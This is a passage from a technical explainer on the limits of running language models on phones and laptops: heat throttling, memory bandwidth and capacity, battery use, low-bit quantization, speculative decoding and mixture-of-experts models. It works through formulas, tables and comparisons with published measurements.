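The Neural Engine ended up faster than MLX on the GPU, but LiteRT-LM on the GPU was still 23% faster than the Neural Engine. The chip's own temperature is a more likely cause of the GPU's early slowdown than the case's temperature, because by the formula, a phone drawing 10 watts warms its case by less than 5°C in 35 seconds.

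Majima attributes the Neural Engine's endurance to its lower power. On a Mac, where software can read the chip's power, the model drew 12.7 watts on the Neural Engine and about 25 on the GPU. A processor that draws less power heats up more slowly, but energy per token determines how fast it can run once the phone is hot. If all three programs ended up drawing the same power, as Majima expects, LiteRT-LM on the GPU used the least energy per token.

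The comparison is also less reliable because it is one developer's test on one phone and the Core ML version looks back over only a limited stretch of text, which saves work as the answer grows.

Cai and colleagues' measurements allow a similar calculation for an Android phone, the OnePlus 15. Multiplying energy per token by speed gives the main chip's power, which was 5 to 7 watts for every processor, more than a phone can sustain. The table shows the speed at 4 watts, assuming energy per token stays the same.

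| Model | Processor | Writing speed when cool (tokens/s) | Estimated speed at 4 W (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | CPU | 56 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GPU | 50 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | NPU | 23 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CPU | 14 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GPU | 12 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | NPU | 17 | 10 |

With the small model, the NPU would be the slowest processor both at the start and after an hour, but with the larger one it would stay slightly faster than the others. The settings that Cai and colleagues tested halved the NPU's energy per token, so they could also nearly double its sustained speed.

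Murthy, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Matters*, found a clearer advantage for the NPU on a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone. Over 100 consecutive runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, the chip averaged 41°C on the NPU and 51°C on the CPU. In a separate 15-minute stress test, the CPU reached 82°C and slowed down, while the NPU settled at 66°C without slowing down.

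The NPU also used 2.5 times less energy per request. However, each request included an image, which NPUs process 20 to 45 times as fast as CPUs, so the saving would probably be smaller for text alone.

*Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports the same pattern on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. The Pi slowed by 24% after 14 to 17 minutes of running a similar kind of model on its CPU, while an NPU kept its speed and stayed about 30°C cooler. NPUs can therefore run cooler than CPUs and keep their speed, but how well they do so with text models on a phone depends heavily on the model and the software.

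### Slowing down before the limit

Phones usually cut the processor's frequency sharply or pause the model only once they are hot. EnerInfer, an energy-saving system by Zou and colleagues, tries to predict the temperature and slow down earlier.

Its predictor is a linear formula that estimates the temperature up to 21 seconds ahead. The inputs are the case temperatures of the last 20 seconds and the power that the NPU is expected to draw at a given frequency. The team fitted the formula to about 30,000 stretches of data recorded at room temperature, and its average error was 0.16°C.

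While the phone is cool, EnerInfer only tries to save energy. If it predicts that the case will reach 42°C within 21 seconds, it switches to a different rule. For each combination of NPU and memory frequencies, it calculates a score:

score = tokens written before the limit − tokens written after the limit

Suppose one setting writes 20 tokens per second and would reach 42°C after 5 seconds. Over 21 seconds it scores 100 for the tokens written before that point and loses 320 for those written after, a total of −220. A setting that writes 10 tokens per second and stays below the limit scores 210, so EnerInfer chooses the slower setting. It repeats the calculation every second and does not need to know how long the answer will be, which is hard to predict.

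Zou and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a phone whose case started at 37°C. At maximum frequency, the phone reached 42°C after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. With the energy-saving frequencies alone, it took 165 seconds to reach 42°C and wrote 1,784 tokens. Adding temperature control while keeping the minimum speed extended the time by 32%, to about 218 seconds, and the phone wrote 28% more tokens. Without a minimum speed, the phone stayed below 42°C for more than 350 seconds.

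Most of the gain therefore came from running more slowly from the start. Prediction helped the phone make good use of the heat it could still absorb before getting too hot, but could not increase that amount.

### Do ordinary requests get that far?

Some researchers think that heat rarely matters in everyday use. Geyko and colleagues say that a single request finishes within seconds and that the phone cools before the next one. Xiao and colleagues think people usually send separate requests more than 30 seconds apart, and suggest running the processor faster at the start of an answer. Zou and colleagues used replies of about 180 to 400 tokens to represent real tasks. These researchers assumed what typical use looks like rather than recording it.

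If the assumptions are right, pauses for reading keep the phone below its heat limit during chat. The example model writes a 200-token reply in 16 seconds, which warms the case by about 1.3°C. Reading the reply at 4.8 tokens per second takes another 42 seconds, during which the phone draws perhaps 0.8 watts. If someone kept asking questions at this pace, the phone would draw an average of about 2.2 watts and the case would settle at 36°C. A bright screen that drew an extra watt throughout would bring the case to about 41°C, just below the limit.

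By the same reasoning, one of Tummalapalli and colleagues' recommendations is doubtful. They rate the iPhone 16 Pro as unsuitable for an agent that handles more than 20 requests an hour, but their test left one second between answers. Twenty answers as long as those in the test take only about 11 minutes. Even if the phone drew 10 watts while answering, it would average about 2.3 watts over the hour, which it could sustain.

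Heat matters more for long tasks. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need almost seven minutes at full speed, but the phone can hold that speed for only five. Agents that work through many steps without waiting for the user, or software that summarizes a large collection of documents, would run mostly at the lower, sustained speed.

A phone may also be warm before the model starts. Xiao and colleagues found that models ran more slowly on a phone that started above 35°C than on one that started below 30°C, and that short tasks slowed more than long ones. When the researchers ran an image-recognition app alongside the language model, the battery warmed from 28°C to 47°C within five answers. A model on a phone that is navigating in a hot car could therefore slow down during its first reply.

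## Which limit binds first, on which device and for which task?

Memory bandwidth is the first limit for short replies on almost any device. On a phone, heat becomes the limit after about five minutes of continuous text generation. Long documents and software agents are more likely to exhaust memory capacity, and an agent that works all day also drains the battery. On a plugged-in laptop, the main limit is bandwidth.

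### One calculation for the four limits

Three formulas combine the limits:

- fit: parameters + KV cache + buffers must be no larger than free memory
- sustained speed = the smaller of (usable bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token) and (sustained power ÷ energy per token)
- daily output = battery energy the owner is willing to spend ÷ energy per token

The speed formula leaves out the processor, which matters mostly while the model reads a prompt.

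The table uses the formulas to estimate results for four devices. The estimates assume that usable bandwidth is two thirds of the rated figure, because Xin and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B on a phone reached about two thirds of the theoretical speed. The standard phone has 8 GB of memory and cannot hold the 8-billion-parameter example, so it runs a model half the size, which uses half the energy per token. Its rated bandwidth is 50 GB per second, the bottom of the range that the Edge AI and Vision Alliance gives for phones. Both phones have a 5,000 milliamp-hour battery. The thin laptop is the 13-inch MacBook Air, and the plugged-in laptop has Nvidia's RTX Spark chip with 128 GB of memory.

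| | Standard phone | Premium phone | Thin laptop | Plugged-in laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free memory | 4 GB | 8 GB | 10 GB | About 120 GB |
| Model at 4 bits | 2 GB | 4 GB | 4 GB | 4 GB |
| Usable bandwidth | 33 GB/s | 51 GB/s | 102 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Speed that bandwidth allows | 17 tokens/s | 13 tokens/s | 26 tokens/s | 50 tokens/s |
| Sustained power | 4 W | 4 W | 11 W | 45 W |
| Energy per token | 0.25 J | 0.5 J | 0.5 J | 0.5 J |
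| Speed that heat allows | 16 tokens/s | 8 tokens/s | 22 tokens/s | 90 tokens/s |
| Battery | 69,000 J | 69,000 J | 194,000 J | Mains |

If the premium phone generates a single answer without stopping, memory bandwidth limits it to 13 tokens per second from the start, and heat reduces that to 8 after about 3,800 tokens. The phone has used a tenth of its battery after 14,000 tokens, and the KV cache fills the free memory after about 27,000.

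The standard phone reaches the limits in a different order. Heat barely slows it, because its bandwidth already holds it to about the speed that 4 watts can sustain. If its model stores as much cache per token as Llama 3.1 8B, the phone's memory is full after about 11,000 tokens, well before the 28,000 tokens it takes to use a tenth of the battery.

### Why faster memory runs into the heat limit

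Reading memory at full speed takes the same power whatever the size of the model:

memory power = bandwidth × energy per bit

A smaller model reads fewer bits for each token but generates more tokens per second, so memory traffic stays the same. At 76.8 GB per second and 5 picojoules per bit, the phone uses about 3.1 watts on this traffic. It would use 2.3 watts at the 3.7 picojoules per bit that Lee and colleagues use, and 6.1 watts at the 10 picojoules that Ortega and colleagues assume. A phone can give off only about 4 watts of heat in total.

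The processor and the rest of the phone also use energy for each token. The premium phone uses half a joule for every 4 GB read, or 0.125 joules per gigabyte, so 4 watts can sustain only 32 GB per second. That rate is less than half the rated bandwidth, and it is the same for models of any size as long as energy per token grows in proportion to size.

If a manufacturer doubled the bandwidth without reducing the energy needed to move each bit, the phone would write a short reply about twice as fast, but a long answer would still settle at 8 tokens per second. To keep reading memory at the full 76.8 GB per second, the phone would have to cut its total energy use to about 0.2 joules per token. Laptops have more power available. At 5 picojoules per bit, memory traffic at full speed would take 6 of the MacBook Air's 11 watts and 12 of the RTX Spark's 45.

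Zou and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. They found that memory added little heat to their phone's case and that the NPU caused most of the warming. But their phone was moving little data. It ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and generated about 17 tokens per second, which means reading roughly 13 GB per second from memory. At 5 picojoules per bit, that takes only about half a watt. Part of the energy for moving bits also turns into heat in the main chip, which contains the circuits at the processor's end of the memory connection.

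### Four tasks on four devices

The short reply is the familiar 200-token answer to a 1,000-token email. In the document task, the model reads 32,768 tokens, about 25,000 words, and answers a question about them in 300 tokens. In the reasoning task, it writes 20,000 tokens of working before it answers. The agent takes one step a minute for 16 hours. In each step it reads 1,000 new tokens and writes 200, and it keeps 32,768 tokens of text in its cache throughout.

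Each cell shows the limit that binds first. The cache uses 16 bits per number. Reading times assume that every device runs 16 trillion operations per second, the speed Cai and colleagues measured on a phone's NPU.

| Task | Standard phone | Premium phone | Thin laptop | Plugged-in laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | Bandwidth: 12 s to write | Bandwidth: 16 s to write | Bandwidth: 8 s to write | Bandwidth: 4 s to write |
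| Long document | Capacity: needs 6.8 GB, has 4 | Capacity: needs 8.8 GB, has 8 | Processor: 33 s to read, 24 s to write | Processor: 33 s to read, 12 s to write |
| 20,000 reasoning tokens | Capacity: full after 11,000 tokens | Heat: 42 min, 14% of charge | Heat: 15 min, 5% of charge | Bandwidth: 7 min |
| Agent, 16 hours | Capacity: needs 6.8 GB, has 4 | Capacity: needs 8.8 GB, has 8 | Battery: 71% of charge | Bandwidth: 8 s to write each step |

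The short reply costs at most 0.2% of a charge on any of the battery-powered devices.

On the premium phone, the reasoning task takes 20,000 ÷ 8 = 2,500 seconds, or 42 minutes, and uses 10,000 joules. The phone writes faster for the first five minutes, which cuts about three minutes from this estimate, but the growing cache adds about four and raises battery use to 16%. The standard phone can finish the task if it stores its cache at 8 bits per number. It then needs about 21 minutes and 7% of its charge, but its model has half as many parameters as the premium phone's.

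With an 8-bit cache, the agent needs 6.6 GB, which fits on the premium phone, so the battery becomes the limit instead of memory. Each step uses about 130 joules, so 960 steps would use 1.8 charges. On a tenth of a charge, the agent could take about 53 steps a day, or one every 18 minutes. Heat isn't a limit at one step a minute, because the phone averages about 2.2 watts. On the standard phone, even an 8-bit cache is too large, and with a 4-bit cache the agent would use about nine tenths of a charge.

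For the long document, the processor and software matter more than the table suggests. At the speeds Cai and colleagues measured with Qwen 2.5 7B on a OnePlus 15, reading the document would take about 23 seconds on the NPU and more than nine minutes on the CPU. They tested prompts of only 256 tokens, so the real times would probably be longer.

Long prompts also increase the share of energy used for reading. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that a Xiaomi 15 Pro used 16 to 26 times as much energy to write answers as to read prompts. In the document task, however, the CPU would use about 2,600 joules to read the text and about 200 to write the answer. On the NPU, reading and writing would use about the same amount of energy.

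The owner of a plugged-in laptop with 128 GB would probably choose a larger model than the example. A dense model of 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB, which fits easily, but bandwidth would limit it to 13 tokens per second. The reasoning task would take 25 minutes instead of 7.

### Where the estimates miss

The speed estimates are roughly accurate for models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on recent devices. The phone estimates in the table below all use the premium phone's bandwidth.

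| Model and device | Estimate (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion, OnePlus 15 (CPU) | 27 | 25 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion, Xiaomi 14 (CPU) | 27 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, OnePlus 15 (NPU) | 13 | 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MacBook Pro with M4 Pro (GPU) | 39 | 46 |

Cai and colleagues made the phone measurements. The estimate is much too high for the Xiaomi 14, which has a 2023 chip, so older phones are likely to perform below what their rated bandwidth suggests.

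The laptop figure is the speed for summarizing news articles in *GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026), which ran five models on an M4 Pro with 273 GB per second of memory bandwidth. Its speeds for multiple-choice questions look wrong. Llama 3.2 3B, a 2 GB file, appears to write 176 tokens per second, which would require reading 352 GB per second, more than the laptop's bandwidth. The answers were very short, so the timer may have counted the first token but not the time it took. The study's energy figures can't be used to test the estimate because they assume the whole laptop draws 10 watts.

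Krause's hour-long run on an iPhone 18 Pro is the best check on the reasoning task, because the model it ran uses nearly as many parameters per token as the example. At the run's average of 8.1 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens would take 41 minutes, almost exactly as estimated. The times match because two errors in the estimate cancelled out. The phone gave off about 5.5 watts rather than the estimated 4, and it used about 0.68 joules per token rather than 0.5. The task would take 24% of that phone's smaller battery, compared with the estimated 18%.

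The formulas are too optimistic for small models. If the example were scaled down to 1.5 billion parameters, it would use 0.09 joules per token, and a phone could write 43 tokens per second without overheating. The iPhone 16 Pro tested by Tummalapalli and colleagues slowed from 40 tokens per second to 24, even though it started below that limit. Starting computations and keeping the chip awake take energy however small the model is, so energy per token shrinks less than the model does. The chip can also overheat before the case does.

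The energy estimate was the furthest off. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the CPU of a Galaxy S25 Ultra, each summarizing a short text in up to 100 tokens. They repeated every run 30 times, let the phone cool for 200 seconds between runs and subtracted its idle power. Google's Gemma 2 9B used more than 300 joules per summary, or about 3 joules per token, which is five times the estimate for a model of that size. At that rate, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would use almost 90% of a full charge.

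The software settings probably explain part of the gap. Ehsani and colleagues ran eight threads on the CPU, while Cai and colleagues used only three cores and measured about half a joule per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Loading the model or starting the program may also add a fixed amount of energy to each run, since even a model with half a billion parameters used about 50 joules. An app that runs a large model on every CPU core could drain a phone several times as fast as the table implies.

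The same study supports counting only active parameters when estimating speed and energy use. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, ranked second of the eight models in both, close to dense models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. It ranked fifth in memory use because all its parameters had to stay loaded.

### Why experts disagree about which limit comes first

Much of the published disagreement comes from different assumptions about the task. In an essay summarized by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, Vikas Chandra and Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi call memory bandwidth the real bottleneck and say TOPS gets too much attention. They recommend short bursts of work, after which the phone returns to low power. The table supports their view for such bursts. Their main advice, to compress models further, also holds for long answers, because a model with fewer bytes to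 read takes less time and energy per token.

Tummalapalli and colleagues rank heat as the first limit on phones, but they compare it with peak computing speed, which rarely limits text generation. They agree that memory bandwidth sets the speed of generation. Their test, 20 essays generated back to back, is also much closer to the reasoning task than to chat. They rate both phones as suitable for 5 to 10 requests an hour. Of their four devices, heat limited only the two phones, and memory bandwidth limited the Raspberry Pi with an added NPU.

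The argument that memory capacity is the first limit applies to agents that do office chores, such as finding an email, answering it and sending a calendar invitation. The model needs instructions for every tool it can use, which can take up thousands of tokens before the owner asks for anything, and it also has to read the emails and messages. A useful agent would therefore need a model of at least 7 billion parameters and room for about 32,000 tokens of text. The most pessimistic estimate is that this would take almost 16 GB for the model alone, which would rule out nearly every phone and most laptops until devices have 24 or 32 GB.

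The 16 GB figure is too high for current models. The example needs 8.8 GB, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which has a smaller cache, needs about 6.2 GB and fits on a 12 GB phone. Quantizing the cache would save more memory. The objection is that compression reduces accuracy, and an agent has little to spare when it must call tools precisely or combine facts from several messages. It is therefore more useful to ask how much accuracy an agent loses with an 8-bit cache than how many gigabytes it needs at full precision. Either way, a standard 8 GB phone has too little memory for a 7-billion-parameter model with that much text.

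Another part of the argument is that agents become very slow as the text grows, because the phone has to read it all before answering. At 16 trillion operations per second, reading 32,768 tokens and then writing 200 would take nearly a minute, or about 3.5 written tokens per second. But if the phone keeps the cache in memory between steps, it has to read the whole text only once, and each later step takes about 25 seconds, nearly all of it spent writing.

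Keeping the cache makes memory capacity a larger problem for an agent than for a chat. The agent in the table works for less than half of each minute and uses battery and produces heat mainly during that time, but it occupies 6.6 GB of the premium phone's memory all day. If the owner opens a large game and the operating system removes the model to make room, the phone has to load the model and read the whole text again. Krause's system avoids much of this by leaving most of the parameters and the cache in flash storage, and Krause has run browser and Android agents with it on phones.

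Cai and colleagues emphasize software because all four phones they tested had 16 GB of memory and started each test cool, so software made the largest difference. Besides the tenfold gap in reading speed, a poor match between threads and cores changed performance by up to 35%.

If better software cut the premium phone's energy per token from 0.5 to 0.4 joules, the phone could sustain 10 tokens per second instead of 8. Cai and colleagues' energy-saving settings also slow writing by about 14%, which would lower the speed that bandwidth allows from 13 tokens per second to 11. Heat and bandwidth would then limit the phone almost equally. Cai and colleagues estimate that these settings would make a set of mathematics questions take 16% longer but would not slow a set of questions about long documents, where the phone spends most of its time reading.

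The small models that Zou and colleagues tested on a high-end phone write much faster than people read, so they see room to slow the chip. On a mid-range phone, slowing the chip produced only 26 to 27% more tokens per joule, about half the gain on the high-end one. The example model has little speed to spare once the phone is hot. Nobody reads hidden reasoning or an agent's intermediate steps, so any slowdown there makes the owner wait longer for the result.

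Another way to compare the limits directly is to ask how large a model can be and still keep up with a reader. Patel and Wisdom (2023), in *On Device AI*, estimated this for the iPhone 14. They set aside half the memory bandwidth for other uses and required 8.3 tokens per second, which gave a limit of about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits. That speed corresponds to reading 250 words per minute at two tokens per word. At four tokens for every three words, the same reader needs only 5.6 tokens per second, which would raise the limit to about 6 billion parameters.

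When the premium phone generates text at the average reading speed of 4.8 tokens per second, its usable bandwidth allows a dense model of about 21 billion parameters. Free memory allows 14 billion, and heat allows about 13 billion if energy per token grows in proportion to model size. Bandwidth, the limit that Patel and Wisdom identified in 2023, is now the least restrictive of the three for someone reading along. If the answer ends before the phone gets hot, memory capacity is the most restrictive.

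## Can software get round the limits?

Software can loosen each limit, but usually by giving up some accuracy, memory or speed. Storing parameters in fewer bits, guessing several tokens at a time and using only part of a large model all reduce the bytes a phone reads for each token. Keeping parameters in flash storage lets a phone run a model larger than its working memory. Energy per token is harder to reduce. In one test on an iPhone, shrinking an 8-billion-parameter model from 4 bits per parameter to about 1 tripled its writing speed but only halved the energy per token.

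### Fewer bits per parameter

At 2 bits per parameter, the example model would take up 2 GB instead of 4 GB, and its maximum speed on the phone would double to 38 tokens per second. But a 2-bit number can take only four values, and rounding a finished model that coarsely seriously degrades it. Developers therefore use quantization-aware training, which includes the rounding in the training so that the model's parameters adjust to it.

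In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple describes how it did this for a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on its phones. Before each training calculation, the software replaces every parameter w with a rounded version:

rounded w = s × (clamp(round(w ÷ s + z)) − z)

Here s is the step between allowed values, z centres them on zero, and "clamp" limits the result to the available range. If s is 0.1, the four allowed values are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. A parameter of 0.12 is rounded to 0.15, and a parameter of 0.4 is clamped to 0.15.

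The training algorithm measures the errors that the rounded model makes and adjusts the unrounded parameters to reduce them. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the errors don't show which way to move it. The standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, calculates the adjustment as if the rounding had not happened.

At 2 bits, each parameter can take only four values, so the size of the step between them matters a great deal. A step large enough to cover a few extreme parameters rounds most of the ordinary ones to the two middle values, while a small step leaves the extreme ones out of range. Apple lets training adjust the step for each table of parameters, starting from an estimate based on the bulk of the parameters in that table. It then trains small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, to correct some of the remaining errors.

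The compressed model scored 64.4 on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, compared with 67.8 at 16 bits. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, it fell from 85.1 to 82.3. Compression shrank its parameters from about 6 GB to 0.75 GB. Apple's larger server model, at 3.6 bits, lost less than a point on MMLU and gained a point on IFEval. Much of the loss in accuracy may therefore happen below 4 bits, although the two models also differ in size and compression method.

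*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes Apple's phone model as using a lookup table of values instead of a uniform 2-bit scheme, but Apple itself describes evenly spaced 2-bit values.

Apple also changed the model's structure so that it processes prompts faster. The last 37.5% of the layers reuse the KV cache of the earlier ones, so the phone can skip the last layers during prefill, which cuts the wait for the first word by about 37.5%.

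### Where low-bit models break down

PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, has compressed a model to less than 2 bits per parameter. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes two versions of Qwen 3.6 27B, a dense model that takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 18 GB in a good 4-bit version. In the smaller version, every parameter is either −1 or +1, and each group of 128 parameters appears to share one 16-bit scale factor. That makes 1 + 16 ÷ 128 = 1.125 bits per parameter, or 3.9 GB. The larger version also allows zero. Three possible values need at least 1.58 bits, and the scale factor brings the total to 1.71 bits per parameter, or 5.9 GB.

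PrismML tested both versions on 15 benchmarks:

| Skill | 16 bits | 1.71 bits | 1.125 bits | Points lost at 1.125 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 3.6 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 6.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| Understanding images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 13.0 |
| Agent tasks and tool calls | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
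| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 8.9 |

PrismML says that tool calling stays within a few points of the original. This understates the larger version's 6-point loss and is wrong for the smaller version, whose largest loss is on agent tasks. Agent tasks are the ones for which people would most like a large model on a phone.

Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits may make its tool calls less reliable, because a program has to read them and one wrong character can make a call fail. fiveangle reports this failure in *Flashchat*, a version of Dan Woods's program for running a 397-billion-parameter model on a laptop. With most of the parameters at 2 bits, the model wrote good ordinary text but put backslashes where the quotation marks around names should be, which made its tool calls unreliable. The tool calls worked at 4 bits.

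For a phone owner, the useful comparison is with other models that take up the same memory. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* gives a score of 72.7 for a conventionally compressed 9.4 GB version of the same Qwen model. PrismML's 3.9 GB version scores 76.1, so its method is better than ordinary quantization at this size. All these scores are PrismML's own measurements.

The model also only narrowly fits on a phone. PrismML says an iPhone with 12 GB of memory gives an app about 6 GB for a model, less than the 8 GB assumed in the earlier memory budget. With 6 GB, the 4-bit example would have room for about 11,000 tokens of text instead of 27,000.

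### What fewer bits do to speed and energy

PrismML has also released a 1-bit model the same size as the running example. *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit*, the model's download page, compares it with a 4-bit version on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the page's figures.

| | 4 bits | About 1 bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (tokens/s) | 14 | 44 | 3.1 |
| Reading (tokens/s) | 348 | 377 | 1.1 |
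| Energy per token written | 0.51 J | 0.24 J | 2.1 |
| Power while writing | 7 W | 11 W | 1.5 |
| Writing speed at 4 W (tokens/s) | 8 | 16 | 2.1 |

The 4-bit version uses almost exactly the half joule per token assumed in the example. Using fewer bits made writing faster but hardly changed reading speed, which is consistent with the earlier formulas. The 4-bit version draws more power, so the phone reaches its heat limit sooner. Once the phone is hot, the 4-bit version's speed advantage falls to twofold.

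A straight line through the two energy measurements gives about 0.33 joules per token at 2 bits and 0.14 at zero. The second figure is a rough estimate of the energy the phone uses for everything except reading the parameters from memory, such as arithmetic and keeping the chip powered on. The same calculation for a Mac with an M4 Pro chip, using the page's 16-bit and 1-bit figures, gives 0.17 joules at zero bits. Even if its parameters took up no space, a model of this size would therefore still use more than a quarter of the energy of the 4-bit version.

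The 27-billion-parameter model shows the effect of that remaining energy. Its 1-bit version reads about as many bytes per token as the 4-bit 8B model and writes about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. According to Notebookcheck, a full charge is enough for about 67,000 tokens. If the battery holds 19 watt-hours, that is about 1 joule per token, twice the figure for the 4-bit 8B model. Part of the gap may arise because the two figures cover different parts of the phone, but the larger model also does more than three times as much arithmetic.

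That arithmetic also slows reading. The 27B model reads 111 tokens per second on the phone, according to the website gmagazine. The 1-bit 8B model reads 3.4 times as fast, which matches the ratio of their parameter counts.

At 1 joule per token, writing 11 tokens per second takes about 11 watts, so the throttling that Notebookcheck reports after little more than five minutes is unsurprising. The benchmark scores come from a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, one question would take more than seven minutes and use 7% of the battery's charge.

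Using fewer bits per parameter helps less with long texts because the KV cache stays the same size. With 32,768 tokens in a 16-bit cache, shrinking the example's parameters to about 1 bit each would cut the traffic per token from 8.3 GB to 5.4 GB, making the model only one and a half times as fast.

### Guessing several tokens and checking them together

While the example model writes, the phone's NPU is idle about 98% of the time, waiting for parameters. Speculative decoding uses this idle time. It works in rounds:

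1. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, one after another.
2. The main model processes all the guesses in a single pass, which requires reading its parameters only once. This gives its own choice at every position.
3. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one that differs from the main model's choice. It replaces that token with the main model's choice and discards the rest.

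If every guess is right, the main model's pass also supplies one extra token, so a round produces between one token and one more than the number of guesses. The text is the same as the main model would have written on its own.

The check is slightly more complicated when the software picks tokens at random. Suppose the draft model gave a token probability q and the main model gives it probability p. The software keeps the token if p is at least q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p ÷ q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the main model gives a higher probability than the draft model did, in proportion to the difference. Each token is then exactly as likely to appear as it would be without the draft model.

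The gain depends on how often the main model accepts a guess. If it accepts each one with probability a and the draft model makes k guesses, the chance that the first i guesses are all right is aⁱ. Adding these chances to the one token that every round produces gives:

tokens per round = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

speed-up = tokens per round ÷ (1 + k × r)

Here r is the draft model's time per token divided by the main model's time per pass. A draft model with half a billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 0.25 GB, a sixteenth of the example's 4 GB, so r is 1/16 if memory limits the speed of both. With four guesses, a round takes 1.25 times as long as an ordinary pass and reads 5 GB.

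| Guesses accepted | Tokens per round | Speed-up | Data read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 GB |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 GB |
| 80% | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 GB |
| 90% | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 GB |

To check four guesses, the NPU processes five tokens in one pass. This takes about 5 milliseconds, far less than the 52 milliseconds needed to load the parameters. Longer drafts help only if enough guesses are accepted. Going from four guesses to eight raises the speed-up from 3.3 to 4.1 at 90% acceptance but lowers it from 1.6 to 1.3 at 50%. Acceptance rates tend to be higher for predictable text, such as code or a summary that repeats phrases from the original.

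The formula is optimistic because it counts only memory time. PrismML trained a draft model that predicts four tokens at a time for Bonsai 27B. On an Nvidia H100, the 1-bit model produced 3.6 tokens per round, according to gmagazine, but it ran only 1.37 times as fast as it did without the draft model. *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* gives a similar speed-up of 1.34 times for the larger version.

The H100 is poorly suited to the method with such a small file. It can read 3.9 GB in little more than a millisecond, but each ordinary pass takes 9.5 milliseconds, so reading memory takes only about an eighth of the time. Checking extra tokens adds to the other work. A phone should gain more, because it needs about 51 milliseconds to read the parameters. At its measured processing speed of 111 tokens per second, the arithmetic for five tokens takes about 45 milliseconds, and most of it could be done while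 the parameters are being read.

The clearest result on a phone comes from Xin and colleagues, whose Sereno system made Llama 3.1 8B 26% faster while giving way to other apps. If the phone drew the same power, a 26% speed-up would cut the energy per token by about a fifth, from 0.5 joules to 0.4. The saving is probably smaller, because the processor does extra work on wrong guesses.

A draft model also takes up memory, 0.86 GB in Sereno's case. *Bonsai 27B dSpark MLX 4bit* lists 0.81 GB for a 4-bit copy of PrismML's draft model, even though it shares some parameters with the main one. On an iPhone that gives an app 6 GB, the 1-bit Bonsai 27B and its draft model would leave about 1.3 GB for the cache and buffers.

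Some models do not need a separate draft model. In multi-token prediction, developers train extra output layers that use the main model's intermediate values to guess several tokens ahead. These layers are usually small, and the main model checks their guesses in the same way.

Diffusion language models go further by starting with a block of blanks or random tokens and improving the whole block over several passes. If the example model refined 32 tokens over 8 passes, it would read 1 GB per token instead of 4 GB. The NPU would need about 32 milliseconds for the arithmetic in each pass, which still fits within the time spent reading memory. With a block of 64 tokens, the arithmetic would take longer than the reading, and the processor would become the limit. Developers have to train a model to write this way, so phone owners can't switch it on themselves.

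### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small part of the layer called the router scores the experts and picks a few. The phone then multiplies by only the chosen experts' parameters.

The table compares two dense models with a model that has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. All three use 4 bits per parameter and run on the example phone. The energy figures are scaled in proportion to the number of active parameters, so they are probably too low for the two models that use only 3 billion.

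| | Dense, 3 billion | Mixture of experts, 30 billion | Dense, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | 1.5 GB | 15 GB | 15 GB |
| Parameters read per token | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 15 GB |
| Highest writing speed | 51 tokens/s | 51 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s |
| Energy per token | 0.19 J | 0.19 J | 1.9 J |
| Speed at 4 W | 21 tokens/s | 21 tokens/s | 2 tokens/s |

The mixture-of-experts model largely avoids the limits on bandwidth and heat but not the limit on memory capacity, because even a phone with 16 GB of memory has only about 12 GB free.

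The saving also mostly disappears while the phone processes a prompt, because different tokens use different experts. *Paging the Experts* (Shams, 2026) describes Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Each of its 40 layers has 256 experts and uses 8 per token. If the router spread its choices evenly, a batch of 128 tokens would use 98% of the experts in each layer, so the phone would have to load almost the whole model for each batch.

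For the 30-billion-parameter model, that takes about 0.2 seconds per batch, four times as long as the arithmetic. Memory would therefore limit the speed of processing the prompt as well as generating the reply, unless the software used batches of 512 tokens or more. In practice, routers send tokens to some experts more often than others, so the effect is somewhat weaker.

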